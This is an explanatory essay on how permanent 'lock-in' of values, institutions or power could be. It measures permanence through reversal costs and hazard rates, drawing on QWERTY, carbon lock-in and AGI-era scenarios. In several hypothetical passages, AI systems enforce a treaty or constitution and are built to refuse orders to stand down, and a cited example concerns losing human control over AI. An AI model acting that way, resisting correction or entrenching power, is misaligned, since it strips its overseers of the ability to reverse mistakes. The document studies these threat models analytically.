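# How permanent is lock-in? Reversal costs, hazard rates and time horizons

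## What lock-in is and why its permanence has degrees

Lock-in is a condition in which an arrangement, or its influence, is very likely to last a very long time. An arrangement here means a set of values, an institution or a distribution of power. Economists made the term familiar in the 1980s with studies of technical standards such as keyboard layouts. Philosophers and AI researchers have since applied it to the possibility that some group, helped by advanced AI, could settle how civilisation runs for thousands or even millions of years. Writers often call such an outcome permanent, but they use the word in different senses. Some mean that nobody could undo the arrangement, others only that nobody is likely to, or that its effects would continue after it had ended. A claim that is true in one of these senses can be false in another.

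### Values, institutions and power

Value lock-in concerns what the people or machines in charge consider good. An example would be a world in which every future government had to revere one religion. Institutional lock-in concerns the rules by which a society makes and enforces its decisions, as when AI systems hold a country to the text of one constitution. Power lock-in concerns who decides. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines that Stalin, in the 1950s, had trained an AI to imitate his personality closely and had filled the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of it. MacAskill argues that such a regime could last indefinitely without interference from abroad.

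Power and values often persist together, but either can persist without the other. A dictator who never dies may still change his values, and a moral code can outlive the government that imposed it. MacAskill thinks the persistence of values matters much more than the survival of any particular person or regime.

### From keyboards to civilisations

Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, described market shares that "become locked-in". The economist Douglas Puffert simplifies Arthur's model in *Path dependence*. Two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers. Some buyers prefer A and some prefer B, but each technology becomes more valuable to the next buyer as more people adopt it. At first their shares rise and fall by chance. Once A leads by more than twenty adoptions, even buyers who would otherwise prefer B do better with A, and everyone chooses it from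 then on. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, concluded that an economy can settle this way on a path that is not necessarily efficient and is "not easy to change by standard tax or subsidy policies".

The best-known case is the QWERTY keyboard, whose history David (1985) tells in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*. The layout grew out of attempts to stop the typebars of an early machine from jamming. At the start of the 1880s the United States had perhaps 5,000 typewriters that used it, and rival designs had already avoided the jamming problem. When touch typing arrived, its teachers adapted it from the beginning to Remington's QWERTY machines. Typists learned QWERTY because offices owned it, and their training gave offices a reason to keep buying it. Other manufacturers could refit their machines cheaply, while typists could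 not easily relearn their skill, so the manufacturers adopted QWERTY. By the mid-1890s the layout had locked in. David calls the general pattern path dependence, meaning that later outcomes depend on earlier events that could have gone otherwise.

Economists disagree about whether QWERTY is a bad outcome. Puffert reports that Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis cited studies giving the rival Dvorak layout an advantage of two to six per cent at most. Nobody enforces QWERTY, and they argued that people keep it because the gain from switching would never cover the cost of retraining typists. The economists were therefore already arguing about the cost of reversal, and none of them needed to claim that QWERTY would last forever.

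Writers on the future of humanity applied the idea on a larger scale. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, described a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy. It could be a world dictatorship or a democratic world republic. Bostrom thought that a singleton "might be perpetually stable" if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challengers from emerging. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, then used the word in his account of existential catastrophe. He wrote that for humanity to lose its potential "means getting locked into a bad set of futures", including extinction and irreversible dystopia.

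MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) brought the idea to general readers. He compares the present to molten glass, which people can still shape but which may cool and set. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls his claim that history shows "early plasticity, later rigidity" one of the argument's contentious premises. Later that year, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman wrote the most detailed technical treatment of the subject, now published by Forethought as *AGI and Lock-in* (2023).

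The word is also still used for smaller cases. *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, for instance, proposes that present-day language models create a feedback loop in which they learn people's beliefs from data, reinforce them in conversation and then absorb them again from new data, narrowing the range of ideas in circulation. The paper reports a loss of diversity in real ChatGPT usage data. Its claim doesn't depend on a world government or a million-year forecast.

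### Why AGI made the question pressing

People have long tried to make their arrangements last, and have mostly failed. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after twelve years. Rulers die and their successors want different things. Soldiers and officials desert, foreign powers invade, and new technologies upset the existing balance.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that it could remove most of these sources of change. A government could replace the soldiers and officials who might turn against it with AI systems that share its goals and would not age. Engineers could store exact copies of those systems in many places, use error correction to keep the copies intact, and consult an unaltered original whenever a later version seemed to be drifting.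 Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that institutions could use such methods to pursue a chosen set of values "for at least millions, and plausibly trillions, of years". They are describing what would be technically feasible, and say much less about whether anyone would choose to do it.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts even the first step. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he points out that firms, cities and nations are already roughly immortal, yet their values often change greatly. Software can also be copied forever but still rots, so an AI that never dies might keep its values no more constant than a city does. But if Finnveden and his colleagues are even partly right, a decision made in the coming decades could last longer than any institution in history, which is why people who expect AGI soon have wanted to know what "permanent" would mean.

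### One treaty, several answers

Much depends on what "lock-in" means, as an invented case shows. Suppose all the world's governments sign a treaty banning one class of engineered pathogens. AI systems inspect every laboratory, and every country's military AI follows the treaty even when its own government orders otherwise. MacAskill sketches agreements of this kind in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, but the details and figures here are illustrations, not predictions. Suppose also that the governments can end the treaty at any time by a nine-tenths vote.

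One measure of the arrangement's permanence is its reversal cost, which is what a named group would have to spend, risk and give up to undo it. The group has to be named because the cost varies so much between groups. A single government that wanted to leave the treaty would have to hide its laboratories from the inspectors and then hold off every other country's armed forces as well as its own. Nine-tenths of the governments acting together could end the treaty with a meeting and a vote, though they would also give up the protection of the ban. The treaty is therefore almost permanent for a government acting alone, even though a large majority could drop it.

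An arrangement is permanent in principle when no actor could change it by any available means. It is permanent in practice when change is possible but unlikely, because it would take too much money or effort or because those able to make it don't want it. The treaty cannot be permanent in principle while the voting clause stands, but it may well be permanent in practice, since nine-tenths of governments may never want the pathogens back. It could also become permanent in principle if the signatories removed the clause and built the AI systems to refuse every order to stand down, provided nobody could overpower or reprogram those systems.

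Some definitions cover only lock-in that is impossible to escape. The EA Forum's entry *Value lock-in* describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". MacAskill objects to definitions that depend on whether escape is possible, because they leave out cases where rulers "could change their views and alter the society" but never do. He regards these as some of the central cases of lock-in.

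Permanence can also be measured by probability. The hazard rate is the chance that an arrangement ends in the next period, given that it has lasted until now. The survival probability is the chance that it is still in place at a stated date. If the treaty has a constant hazard rate of one in a thousand per year, from all causes together, its chance of surviving *t* years is 0.999 to the power *t*. That is about 90 per cent after a century, 37 per cent after a thousand years and one in 22,000 after ten thousand years.

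The probability of reversal depends on who wants it and how badly, as well as on its cost. The governments could repeal the treaty at little cost and still be very unlikely to do so. A lone government might attempt reversal despite a ruinous cost if it feared its neighbours enough.

An arrangement with the same hazard rate can count as secure or insecure depending on the time horizon, the period over which someone claims it will last. A diplomat who wants the ban to hold for her grandchildren's lifetimes can reasonably call it secure. Holden Karnofsky, on his blog Cold Takes, uses "lock-in" for arrangements that stay in place "indefinitely, plausibly for billions of years", and counts change over decades, centuries or millennia as its opposite. By that standard, a treaty that collapsed after three thousand years would count as unstable. To have an even chance of lasting a million years, the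 treaty would need a hazard rate of about one in 1.4 million per year, about 1,400 times lower than the rate assumed above.

### What counts as the same arrangement

These answers mean little until we specify what is supposed to last. After two hundred years, governments might have amended the treaty's text thirty times and replaced the AI systems that enforce it twice, and newer pathogens might have replaced every one on the original list. If no state has held a weapon of the banned class in that time, has the treaty survived?

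Formation Research, an organisation that studies lock-in, defines it as a situation in which a feature of the world is stable for a long time. It proposes to measure this by checking whether the feature stays constant between one date and another much later one. Almost nothing stays exactly constant for that long, so Formation Research adds error bounds, the range of variation within which people would still describe the feature as fundamentally the same. Its example is the Great Wall of China, which is still the same wall even if 0.1% of its parts have moved or changed. The group plans to set the bounds case by case. They must apply to something measurable, so studying the lock-in of values requires finding a variable that can stand in for them.

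A treaty has no obvious unit to count, as a wall has bricks, so whether it lasts can depend on how strictly we describe it. Under a strict description, the original text enforced by the original systems, the treaty ended with its first amendment. If governments had a one-in-ten chance of amending it each year, the treaty in this sense would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of lasting fifty years. If we describe it instead as an enforced world ban on this class of weapon, with the annual hazard rate of one in a thousand, the chance rises to 95 per cent. An even looser description, such as "states accept some limits on weapons", might have been true before anyone signed, in which case we learn nothing about the treaty from the fact that it is still true.

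MacAskill points out that too permissive a standard for lock-in includes things nobody would call lock-in, while too strict a standard misses real cases, such as a society stuck in a cycle of boom and bust, where conditions keep changing but the pattern doesn't. His remark that the liberal values of the American Constitution have persisted for over 250 years "in modified but recognisable form" depends on a fairly loose description of those values. The description is fair, but anyone using it has to decide how much change it allows before looking at the history. Otherwise it is easy to widen the bounds each time something changes and conclude that nothing has changed.

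The description should also specify which sources of change count. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* notes that an institution can be stable against everything except the decisions of certain people. The treaty with its voting clause, for example, might be nearly certain to survive invasion, sabotage and hardware failure, but could still end if the signatories changed their minds.

### Four views and where they part

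Writers have measured permanence in several ways. Ord is concerned with features of civilisation that are "almost impossible to change", which suggests measuring permanence by the cost of reversal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman measure an arrangement's stability by its probability of persisting for a very long time. They define lock-in, however, by how far an event narrows what can happen in the long run, which is also the focus of MacAskill's work on path dependence. This influence may outlast the arrangement. For example, governments might repeal a treaty in its three-hundredth year, but the country that ran its inspections might by then have used that position to become the richest in the world, and might remain so.

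On the remaining view, lock-in occurs when a threshold is harder to cross on the way back, a property called hysteresis. Removing the pressure that caused a change is then not enough to undo it. For example, a frightening outbreak might drive governments to sign the treaty. When the fear fades, the treaty stays because budgets, careers and armies have come to depend on it, and only much stronger pressure in the other direction would end it.

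The disagreements that follow are partly about evidence. A treaty that has stood for two centuries may have hardened with age. Or the fragile treaties may all have failed early, which makes the survivors seem to have grown stronger even if none has, an effect known as winnowing. People also disagree about what holds an arrangement in place best. Enforced lock-in relies on force, surveillance or technical control, and entrenched lock-in on habit, dependence, shared belief or the difficulty of coordinating a change. Finnveden and his colleagues think that AGI could make the chance of change very low, while Hanson sees little reason to expect immortal machines to keep their values. Finally, two people who agree about every hazard rate can still disagree about whether to call the treaty permanent if one is thinking of a century and the other of a million years.

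## Permanence measured by the cost of reversal

In *The Precipice*, as quoted in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Ord describes lock-in as what happens when key aspects of a civilisation's future "are almost impossible to change". One way to make "almost impossible" precise is to measure an arrangement's permanence by the money, risk and loss that undoing it would involve. By this measure, a constitution that a simple majority can amend is less permanent than one that only a revolution could remove, even if both last two hundred years.

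Measuring permanence by the cost of reversal is attractive mainly because it deals with the present. An engineer can price the replacement of a power station this year, and a lawyer can count the votes that a repeal would need, whereas nobody can check a forecast about the year 12,000. The measure also separates arrangements that have survived many attacks from those that nobody has tried to change. And it is useful to people who dislike an arrangement, because they can see from a rising cost of reversal that they should act soon.

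### What goes into the cost

Railway gauge, the distance between the rails, illustrates most parts of the cost of reversal. A railway that changes its gauge has to relay its track and refit or replace its engines and wagons. Puffert points out that it will also hesitate to change unless neighbouring lines do too, since a common gauge saves money on every through journey. This adds a coordination cost to the physical cost. The railway also runs fewer trains during the work and loses revenue. Some people may earn their living by moving goods between trains where the gauges meet, and they may obstruct the change until someone compensates them.

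The cost of reversing a political arrangement also includes the risk of punishment if the attempt fails, which railway companies rarely face. A company that botches a change of gauge loses money, whereas officers who botch a coup may lose their lives, and the ruler they tried to remove sets the penalty.

The technical part includes organisational practices as well as machinery. In *Why Are Institutions the 'Carriers of History'?*, David (1994) says that the information channels and codes an organisation needs in order to function are like highly durable capital assets. An army's ranks, procedures and vocabulary take years to build up, and a government that wanted a different kind of army would have to replace them as well as its tanks. David also stresses shared expectations. Past experience lets people predict one another's behaviour well enough to coordinate without central direction, and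 a new arrangement starts without that experience.

Coordination may be the main obstacle to reversing the largest arrangements. In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with AGI could be so rich that it would hardly notice the economic cost of building a very stable institution, and would find it much harder to get other actors to agree. The same probably applies to dismantling one, except that the institution's defenders may also be able to stop their opponents from meeting at all.

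### From impossible to merely expensive

Lock-in can range from permanent in principle to reversible by anyone tomorrow, with many grades in between. Human extinction is at the permanent end, since nobody would be left to reverse it. *AGI and Lock-in* gives another candidate for that end, in which many independent groups set out to settle space in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently infeasible.

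Arrangements are slightly less permanent than these if nobody can undo them now but somebody might later acquire the means. A regime with an unbeatable robot army would be permanent in principle today, but it might be possible, though difficult, to remove a century later if a rival had found a way to beat the army.

Other arrangements survive because the existing means to end them are spread among people who would have to act together, as the subjects of an unpopular ruler often would. In other cases a single actor could make the change alone, but only by doing itself grave harm, like a small country that leaves the only alliance protecting it. A law that an absolute monarch could repeal in an afternoon is at the bottom of the scale, but it may still last for his whole reign if he likes it.

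### When a group would try

A cost doesn't tell us whether anyone will pay it. Suppose that some army officers are considering whether to overthrow a ruler. Let *q* be their chance of success, *B* what they would gain each year if they won, and *D* the number of years the gain would last. Let *C* be what they spend on the attempt, win or lose, and *P* the penalty if they fail. Their expected gain is *q* times *B* times *D*. Their expected cost is *C* plus the penalty multiplied by the chance of failure. They make the attempt when

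*qBD* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*P*

The following numbers are invented and their units are arbitrary. Let *B* be 10, *D* 20 and *C* 50. If the ruler's police are weak, the officers might have an 80 per cent chance of success and face only exile if they fail, a penalty of 20. They expect to gain 160 and lose 54, so they attempt the coup. Suppose the ruler then introduces close surveillance and executes plotters, which cuts the chance of success to 20 per cent and raises the penalty to 100. The officers now expect to gain 40 and lose 130, so they do not attempt it. The outlay *C* is 50 in both cases, so anyone who considered only the troops, weapons and money that a coup requires would judge the two regimes equally permanent.

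In this example, surveillance deters a coup more than the threat of execution does. If the chance of success is 20 per cent, the officers hold back even when failure means only exile (an expected gain of 40 against an expected cost of 66). If it is 80 per cent, they go ahead even when failure means death (160 against 70). How long they expect to hold power also matters, so instability can protect a ruler who would be easy to remove. Officers who expected to be overthrown after four years would not attempt even a coup with an 80 per cent chance of success and exile as the penalty for failure, since they would gain 32 at a cost of 54.

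The rule simplifies by giving a benefit in twenty years the same weight as one next year and by assuming that the officers are indifferent to risk. A more serious distortion is that it treats them as a single decision-maker, since a reversal can be well worth its cost to a group without being worth it to any single member. Suppose a hundred officers would share the gains and the outlay equally, and each additional officer raises the chance of success by one percentage point. Success is worth 200 in all, or 2 to each officer. An officer who joins adds 0.02 to his own expected gain and spends 0.5 to do it, even before considering punishment, so each would prefer to leave the coup to the others.

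### Pricing the end of a coal plant

Climate researchers have put a money value on reversing "carbon lock-in", the tendency of carbon-intensive technologies to persist and keep out cleaner ones. *Assessing carbon lock-in* (Erickson et al., 2015) calculates the carbon dioxide price that would make it worthwhile to retire equipment before the end of its life. A coal plant's owner has already paid to build it, so keeping it running costs little more than the fuel. A replacement wind farm has to cover its full cost, including construction. The breakeven carbon price is the charge on emissions that makes running the old plant as expensive as building and running the new one.

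The world average for this price was about $30 per tonne of carbon dioxide for coal plants, $20 for gas plants and more than $1,000 for cars with petrol engines. Erickson and his co-authors concluded that coal plants present one of the greatest lock-in risks, even though cars would be far more locked in if permanence were measured only by the cost of reversal. Coal plants last 45 years on average. The coal plants expected between 2015 and 2030 in excess of what a path to two degrees of warming would allow would emit 200 billion tonnes over their lifetimes, compared with 14 billion for the excess cars.

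An arrangement that needs regular renewal is often much easier to let lapse than to end early. Cars wear out, so a government that can't afford to scrap them can wait and influence what people buy next. A judge appointed for life may be nearly impossible to dismiss, but she will eventually retire.

The study also weakens the claim that reversal costs can be estimated from present conditions alone. For a coal plant with a forty-year life, it uses the cost of wind power twenty years ahead, in 2035, which depends on an assumption about how fast that cost will fall. Erickson and his co-authors acknowledge that the results depend heavily on the scenarios compared and on expected fuel prices. The carbon price also does not capture the protection that coal plants get from subsidies, consumer habits and the political influence of established industries, for which the study uses market share as a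 rough proxy. Coal's share of the power market in 2030 was 44 per cent in the high-carbon scenario and 23 per cent in the low-carbon one, which gives coal a score of 1.9. This proxy is reasonable for comparing technologies, but for a government or a moral code, the political and social part, which the study could not express in dollars, may be nearly the whole cost of reversal.

### The QWERTY dispute

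The argument over typewriter keyboards is about whether an arrangement can persist even though reversing it would be cheap. David reported that in US Navy experiments in the 1940s, typists who switched from QWERTY to Dvorak gained enough speed to repay the cost of their retraining within ten days of full-time work. If so, expense does not explain why QWERTY survived. David argued that the costs and gains fell on different people, because a business that retrained its typists would be paying for a skill they could take to another employer. He remarked that the wartime Navy, not a typical employer, ran the experiments.

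Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, rejected the premise that Dvorak is clearly better than QWERTY. In a later paper, *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, they distinguished three degrees of path dependence, which they illustrated with the contest between the VHS and Beta video formats. If the formats were equally good and chance favoured VHS, the path dependence is first-degree, and nobody loses by it. If Beta later turned out to be better, but nobody could have known this when buyers were choosing, it is second-degree. The outcome is regrettable and costly to change, but choosing VHS was not a mistake given what people knew. Third-degree path dependence requires an avoidable error. Either people chose VHS when they could have known that Beta was better and had a feasible way to choose it, or they fail to switch now even though switching would be worth more than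 it costs. Liebowitz and Margolis argue that the case for such errors rests on restrictive assumptions that are unlikely to hold in real markets. They also deny that VHS was the worse format.

Much of their case depends on what they count as a cost. If nobody has organised a move to a better standard because finding out what every user plans to do would be too expensive, they conclude that the cost of switching exceeds the benefit. Coordination does take real effort, but this accounting makes their argument very hard to refute, because whenever people stay with an inferior standard, a defender can say that organising a change must cost more than it would gain. A reversal cost explains why something persists only if we can estimate that cost without relying on the fact that it has persisted. The carbon study does this for the technical cost by working from the prices of fuel and equipment.

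Hossain and Morgan (2009), in *The Quest for QWERTY*, studied the question in a laboratory, where the experimenter decides which of two platforms is better and which gets a head start. Each market has four players of two types, like two buyers and two sellers. Players earn more when more of the opposite type choose the same platform as they do. For the first five rounds only one platform is open, and for the next ten players may choose either. In their own summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), they say that in sixty iterations their subjects never got stuck on the inferior platform, even when it had started with an advantage.

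Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, repeated the experiment with students in Norway and at first got the same result. They then roughly doubled the reward for a player who is the only one of her type on the worse platform with both players of the opposite type, like a single seller facing two buyers. It was still best for everyone to meet on the better platform, but coordination broke down. In one version, fewer than 30 per cent of choices in the last ten rounds went to the better platform. The players didn't settle on the worse one either. In the final set, 27 per cent of them changed their choice from one round to the next, compared with 4 per cent under the original rewards, so Heggedal and Helland do not regard these failures as QWERTY outcomes. But they found that a head start for the worse platform lowered a player's chance of choosing the better one by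 roughly ten percentage points.

These experiments are evidence against the idea that a head start is enough to trap people. They are a weaker test of David's own account, because he gave weight to the cost of relearning a skill, and players in the laboratory could switch platforms without losing any training. Four players who see the results of each round can also coordinate much more easily than millions of typists and employers could.

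Later historical work separates QWERTY's origins from its quality. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, found strong support for the claim that particular historical circumstances shaped the layout. Galbraith and Kay (2025), in *QWERTY the search for optimality and IP complementarity*, argue that it brought real gains in efficiency in its day and question its standing as the model case of an inferior standard. Both can be right, since an accident may establish a good standard. Replacing a good standard may cost as much as replacing a bad one, but people have less reason to do it, so in the attempt rule *B* is lower and *C* is unchanged.

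### Whose cost?

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman decline to use Ord's definition because it requires deciding which actors count and what options they have. They say this is often difficult, for example when someone has created the actors to dislike certain changes. Suppose that AI systems guard a constitution and could stand down at any moment, but their designers made them never want to. If the guards count among those who could make the change, reversal takes almost no effort. If they count as obstacles to it, reversal may require a war, even though the machines and the constitution are the same in both cases.

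A defender of the cost measure can reply by naming the group whose cost each estimate measures, as with the pathogen treaty. The two estimates are then consistent, because the cost of abandoning the constitution is low for the guards and the cost of overturning it is extremely high for the citizens.

However, the choice of group can hide the largest part of the cost. "All the citizens acting together" could end almost any government within days, but an estimate for that group is low because it leaves out the difficulty of getting them to act together. A fair estimate has to begin with the members as they are now, divided and perhaps afraid of one another, and add the cost of bringing them together. One could then compare the possible groups and report the lowest cost. To use illustrative figures again, if a coup would cost 200 units, and a legislature could repeal the constitution at a cost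 of 50 to build a majority and 30 for the repeal itself, the reversal cost is 80. The estimate would also need a date, since new surveillance tools could make the majority harder to build next year, and in a century the legislature might not exist.

Naming a group does less to answer MacAskill's objection about rulers who could change their society but never do. Even if we name those rulers and find that their cost of reversal is zero, the society may stay the same indefinitely. Under the attempt rule, *B* is zero or negative for them, so no cost is low enough to make them act. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, he adds that a dictatorship with AGI might design its population to approve of the regime, and so would not need to watch them. An uprising there could have a low cost and still never happen, because nobody would want one.

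If reversal cost included the difficulty of changing the rulers' minds, a society that had thought about its values for centuries, and would still listen to a good argument, could seem almost as locked in as one that had banned the discussion. *AGI and Lock-in* concedes a similar weakness in its own definition, which does not distinguish a rash decision to fix someone's current best guess from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to change. Reversal cost can make that distinction if it excludes unwillingness. It then shows whether people could correct a mistake once they recognised it. To know how likely they are to do so, we would also need to know who will want a change, how much they will want it and how often they will succeed.

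## Permanence measured by the probability of change

We can measure permanence by how likely a change is, regardless of how difficult it would be. This covers societies whose rulers could change them but never want to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman take this approach in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in*, where they call an institution, or any other feature of the world, very stable when it has "a very high probability to persist for a very long time". By this measure, a regime that its rulers love and a regime that its subjects cannot overthrow are equally permanent if they are equally likely to last.

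### Whose probability?

The definition needs a kind of probability that people can be wrong about. If probability meant only the speaker's confidence, an institution would become more stable whenever the speaker grew more confident that it would last. If it meant the forecast of someone who already knew the future, every institution's probability of surviving to a given date would be either zero or one, so stability would have no degrees.

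Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman choose something in between, which they call pseudo-objective probability. It is the probability an observer would assign if she had watched the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. She would know far more than we do, but would still treat some things as random because nobody could effectively predict them, such as the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born.

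We can be unsure how likely an institution is to end, so it makes sense to say that it is "50% likely to be very stable". This is different from saying that it is moderately stable. Consider two hypothetical charters for a world government. AI systems guard the first, and nobody knows whether their goals will hold, but we think it equally likely that they will or won't. If the goals hold, the charter's chance of ending is one in a million per century, and if they don't, it is one in two. The second charter has no AI guards, and we know that its chance of ending is 6.7 per cent per century. Each charter has about an even chance of lasting a thousand years. After ten thousand years, the first still has a 50 per cent chance of being in place, while the second has a 0.1 per cent chance.

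The two charters also differ in whether further study could reduce the uncertainty. Engineers who tested the AI guards might discover which sort of charter they had, but studying the ordinary charter would not help, since even the observer would give it 6.7 per cent.

In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney similarly distinguishes objective chances from the probabilities that a person's evidence and reasoning can support. He suggests that some features of human institutions or values may be subject to strong lock-in even though we understand societies too poorly to say which.

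### From the hazard rate to the chance of survival

The hazard rate determines the survival probability. Divide the future into very short intervals, and let *λ*(*t*) be the hazard rate at time *t*. The chance of ending in an interval of length *dt* is *λ*(*t*)*dt*, so the chance of surviving it is 1 − *λ*(*t*)*dt*, which is almost exactly exp(−*λ*(*t*)*dt*). To survive until time *t*, the arrangement has to survive every interval up to then. Multiplying all these chances together adds up the exponents, which gives the formula that Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, takes from survival analysis:

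*S*(*t*) = exp(−*H*(*t*))

Here *S*(*t*) is the survival probability and *H*(*t*) is the cumulative hazard, the area under the hazard curve from now until *t*.

The cumulative hazard can be greater than one, so it is not a probability. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on how fast AI development should go, gives an example in which the hazard of irreversibly losing human control over AI is 0.01 a month for a year. The cumulative hazard is then 0.12, and the chance of losing control within the year is 1 − exp(−0.12), or about 11 per cent. A 75 per cent chance corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386. The same arithmetic would apply to the end of a constitution.

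If the hazard rate is a constant *k*, the formula becomes *S*(*t*) = exp(−*kt*). The half-life, the time after which the arrangement has an even chance of still being in place, is then about 0.69/*k*. Age makes no difference under a constant hazard, so a constitution that has lasted three hundred years is as likely to last another century as it was when it was adopted. The general formula also covers hazards that rise or fall with age.

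Dividing a chance per century by a hundred gives a good estimate of the chance per year only when the chance is small. Tarsney mentions the astronomer Martin Rees's estimate that humanity has a 50 per cent chance of not surviving the next century. At a constant rate, that is about 0.69 per cent a year. Dividing by a hundred gives 0.5 per cent a year, which would produce only a 39 per cent chance over the century. For a chance of 1 per cent a century, the division is almost exactly right, at 0.01 per cent a year.

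### How low the rate has to be

The rates in this table are illustrations, and each is constant over time.

| Chance of ending per century | Chance of ending per year | Half-life | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years | Chance of lasting 1 million years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.105% | 660 years | 35% | 0.003% | practically nil |
| 1% | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 90% | 37% | practically nil |
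| 0.1% | 0.001% | 69,000 years | 99% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 0.0001% | 690,000 years | 99.9% | 99% | 37% |

An arrangement with a 1 per cent chance of ending each century would be very durable by ordinary standards, but it would almost certainly end within a million years. An arrangement has even odds of lasting a thousand years if its chance of ending is about 6.7 per cent a century. For even odds of lasting a million years, that chance must be about 0.007 per cent a century, and for a trillion years, the longest period that Finnveden and his colleagues consider plausible, about 7 in 100 billion.

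A "very high probability" is more demanding than even odds. For lock-in to have a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending has to be about one in a million per century, roughly 70 times lower than for even odds.

A forecast without figures can therefore mean very different things. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that the constitution of a global government, aided by AI, could last "for an extremely long time". Half-lives of 7,000 and 700,000 years would both fit that description, but the longer one requires a hazard rate a hundred times lower.

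People can also confuse the risk in one period with the total risk over many. *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) argues that focusing on cumulative risk instead of period risk has led people to overestimate the value of protecting humanity from extinction. The distinction matters as much for lock-in. Suppose an institution has a 10 per cent risk of ending in each century, and so a 35 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years. If new safeguards halve the risk for one century and then lapse, its chance of lasting that long rises only to 37 per cent. If they halve the risk in every century, it rises to 60 per cent.

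### When there are several hazards

Most arrangements could end in more than one way. If the causes are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is the product of the chances of surviving each, so their hazard rates add. For example, a hypothetical constitution with a hazard of 0.05 a century from revolution, 0.01 from invasion and 0.001 from natural disaster has a total hazard of 0.061 a century and a half-life of about 1,140 years.

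Removing the dangers of invasion and disaster altogether would extend the half-life to only 1,390 years, while halving the danger of revolution would extend it to 1,930 years. If revolution became impossible, the half-life would be 6,300 years, and invasion would then be the main limit. The half-life cannot be longer than the largest hazard alone would allow, so a detailed argument that several dangers are negligible proves little about how long lock-in would last if it omits a significant danger.

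The sum also assumes that removing one hazard leaves the others unchanged. A government that made revolution impossible might drive its opponents to seek help from a foreign army, which would increase the risk of invasion.

Even very rare disasters matter for claims about millions of years. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or permanent collapse this century. If that rate stayed constant, an institution as vulnerable to them as humanity is would have a half-life of about 690,000 years, even if nobody rebelled against it. It would have to be more than a million times safer from such disasters to have even odds of lasting a trillion years.

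They argue that a civilisation run by AI could be much safer than ours. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes do most of their worldwide damage by throwing up dust that blocks the sun for years, killing plants and the animals that depend on them. Machines could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. But the ageing Sun will eventually make Earth uninhabitable, so an institution would have to leave the planet to last a trillion years.

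Tarsney adds hazards in this way to estimate how long the benefit of preventing human extinction would last. A later catastrophe could destroy the saved civilisation. The benefit would also end if another intelligent species evolved on Earth or aliens settled our part of the universe, since either would have taken humanity's place if it had gone extinct. He thinks such replacements occur at a rate of at most one in a million per year. If the total rate is much higher, catastrophes must account for most of it.

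### What it would take to last forever

An arrangement with a constant hazard rate, however low, is certain to end eventually, because its cumulative hazard grows without limit. Ord points out that something has a non-zero chance of lasting forever only if its cumulative hazard stays below some fixed bound. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) applies the same condition to civilisation as a whole, which can survive indefinitely only if it eventually becomes safer and safer.

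A regime has a chance of lasting forever only if its hazard falls towards zero fast enough. Two regimes that both have a hazard of 0.1 in their first century and 0.05 in their second can't be told apart from those two centuries, but their long-term prospects may differ. If the first regime's hazard keeps halving each century, its cumulative hazard never exceeds 0.2, and it has an 82 per cent chance of lasting forever. If the second regime's hazard is a third of 0.1 in the third century, a quarter of 0.1 in the fourth, and so on, its cumulative hazard grows slowly but without limit. It has a 75 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, 38 per cent for a million years and 9 per cent for a trillion, but it is certain to end eventually.

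Probably no institution can last forever. According to Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, even an institution that faced no internal threat might meet a stronger alien civilisation, and it would eventually run out of usable resources. Calling such an institution permanent can at most mean that it would last until something outside its control ended it.

The same mathematics applies to how likely a society is to become locked in. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a society with a fixed chance each year of entering a stable state will almost certainly enter one eventually. If the chance is 1 per cent each century, the society has even odds of entering one within about 6,900 years and is nearly certain to do so within 100,000 years.

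The argument depends on a fixed chance of stabilising. If that chance fell quickly enough, its cumulative total would be bounded and the society might remain open to change forever. They reply that if stable states that were once fairly likely have become permanently very unlikely, then the society has already stabilised to at least a small extent. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the feature that stabilises will be a set of rulers or a lasting openness to change.

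### Can anyone know the rate?

The most obvious objection to measuring permanence by probability is that nobody can observe the hazard rate of something that has happened only once, or never. No world government run by AI has existed, so we have no failures to count. Imagining an observer of millions of civilisations gives the probability a meaning, but doesn't give us a way to measure it.

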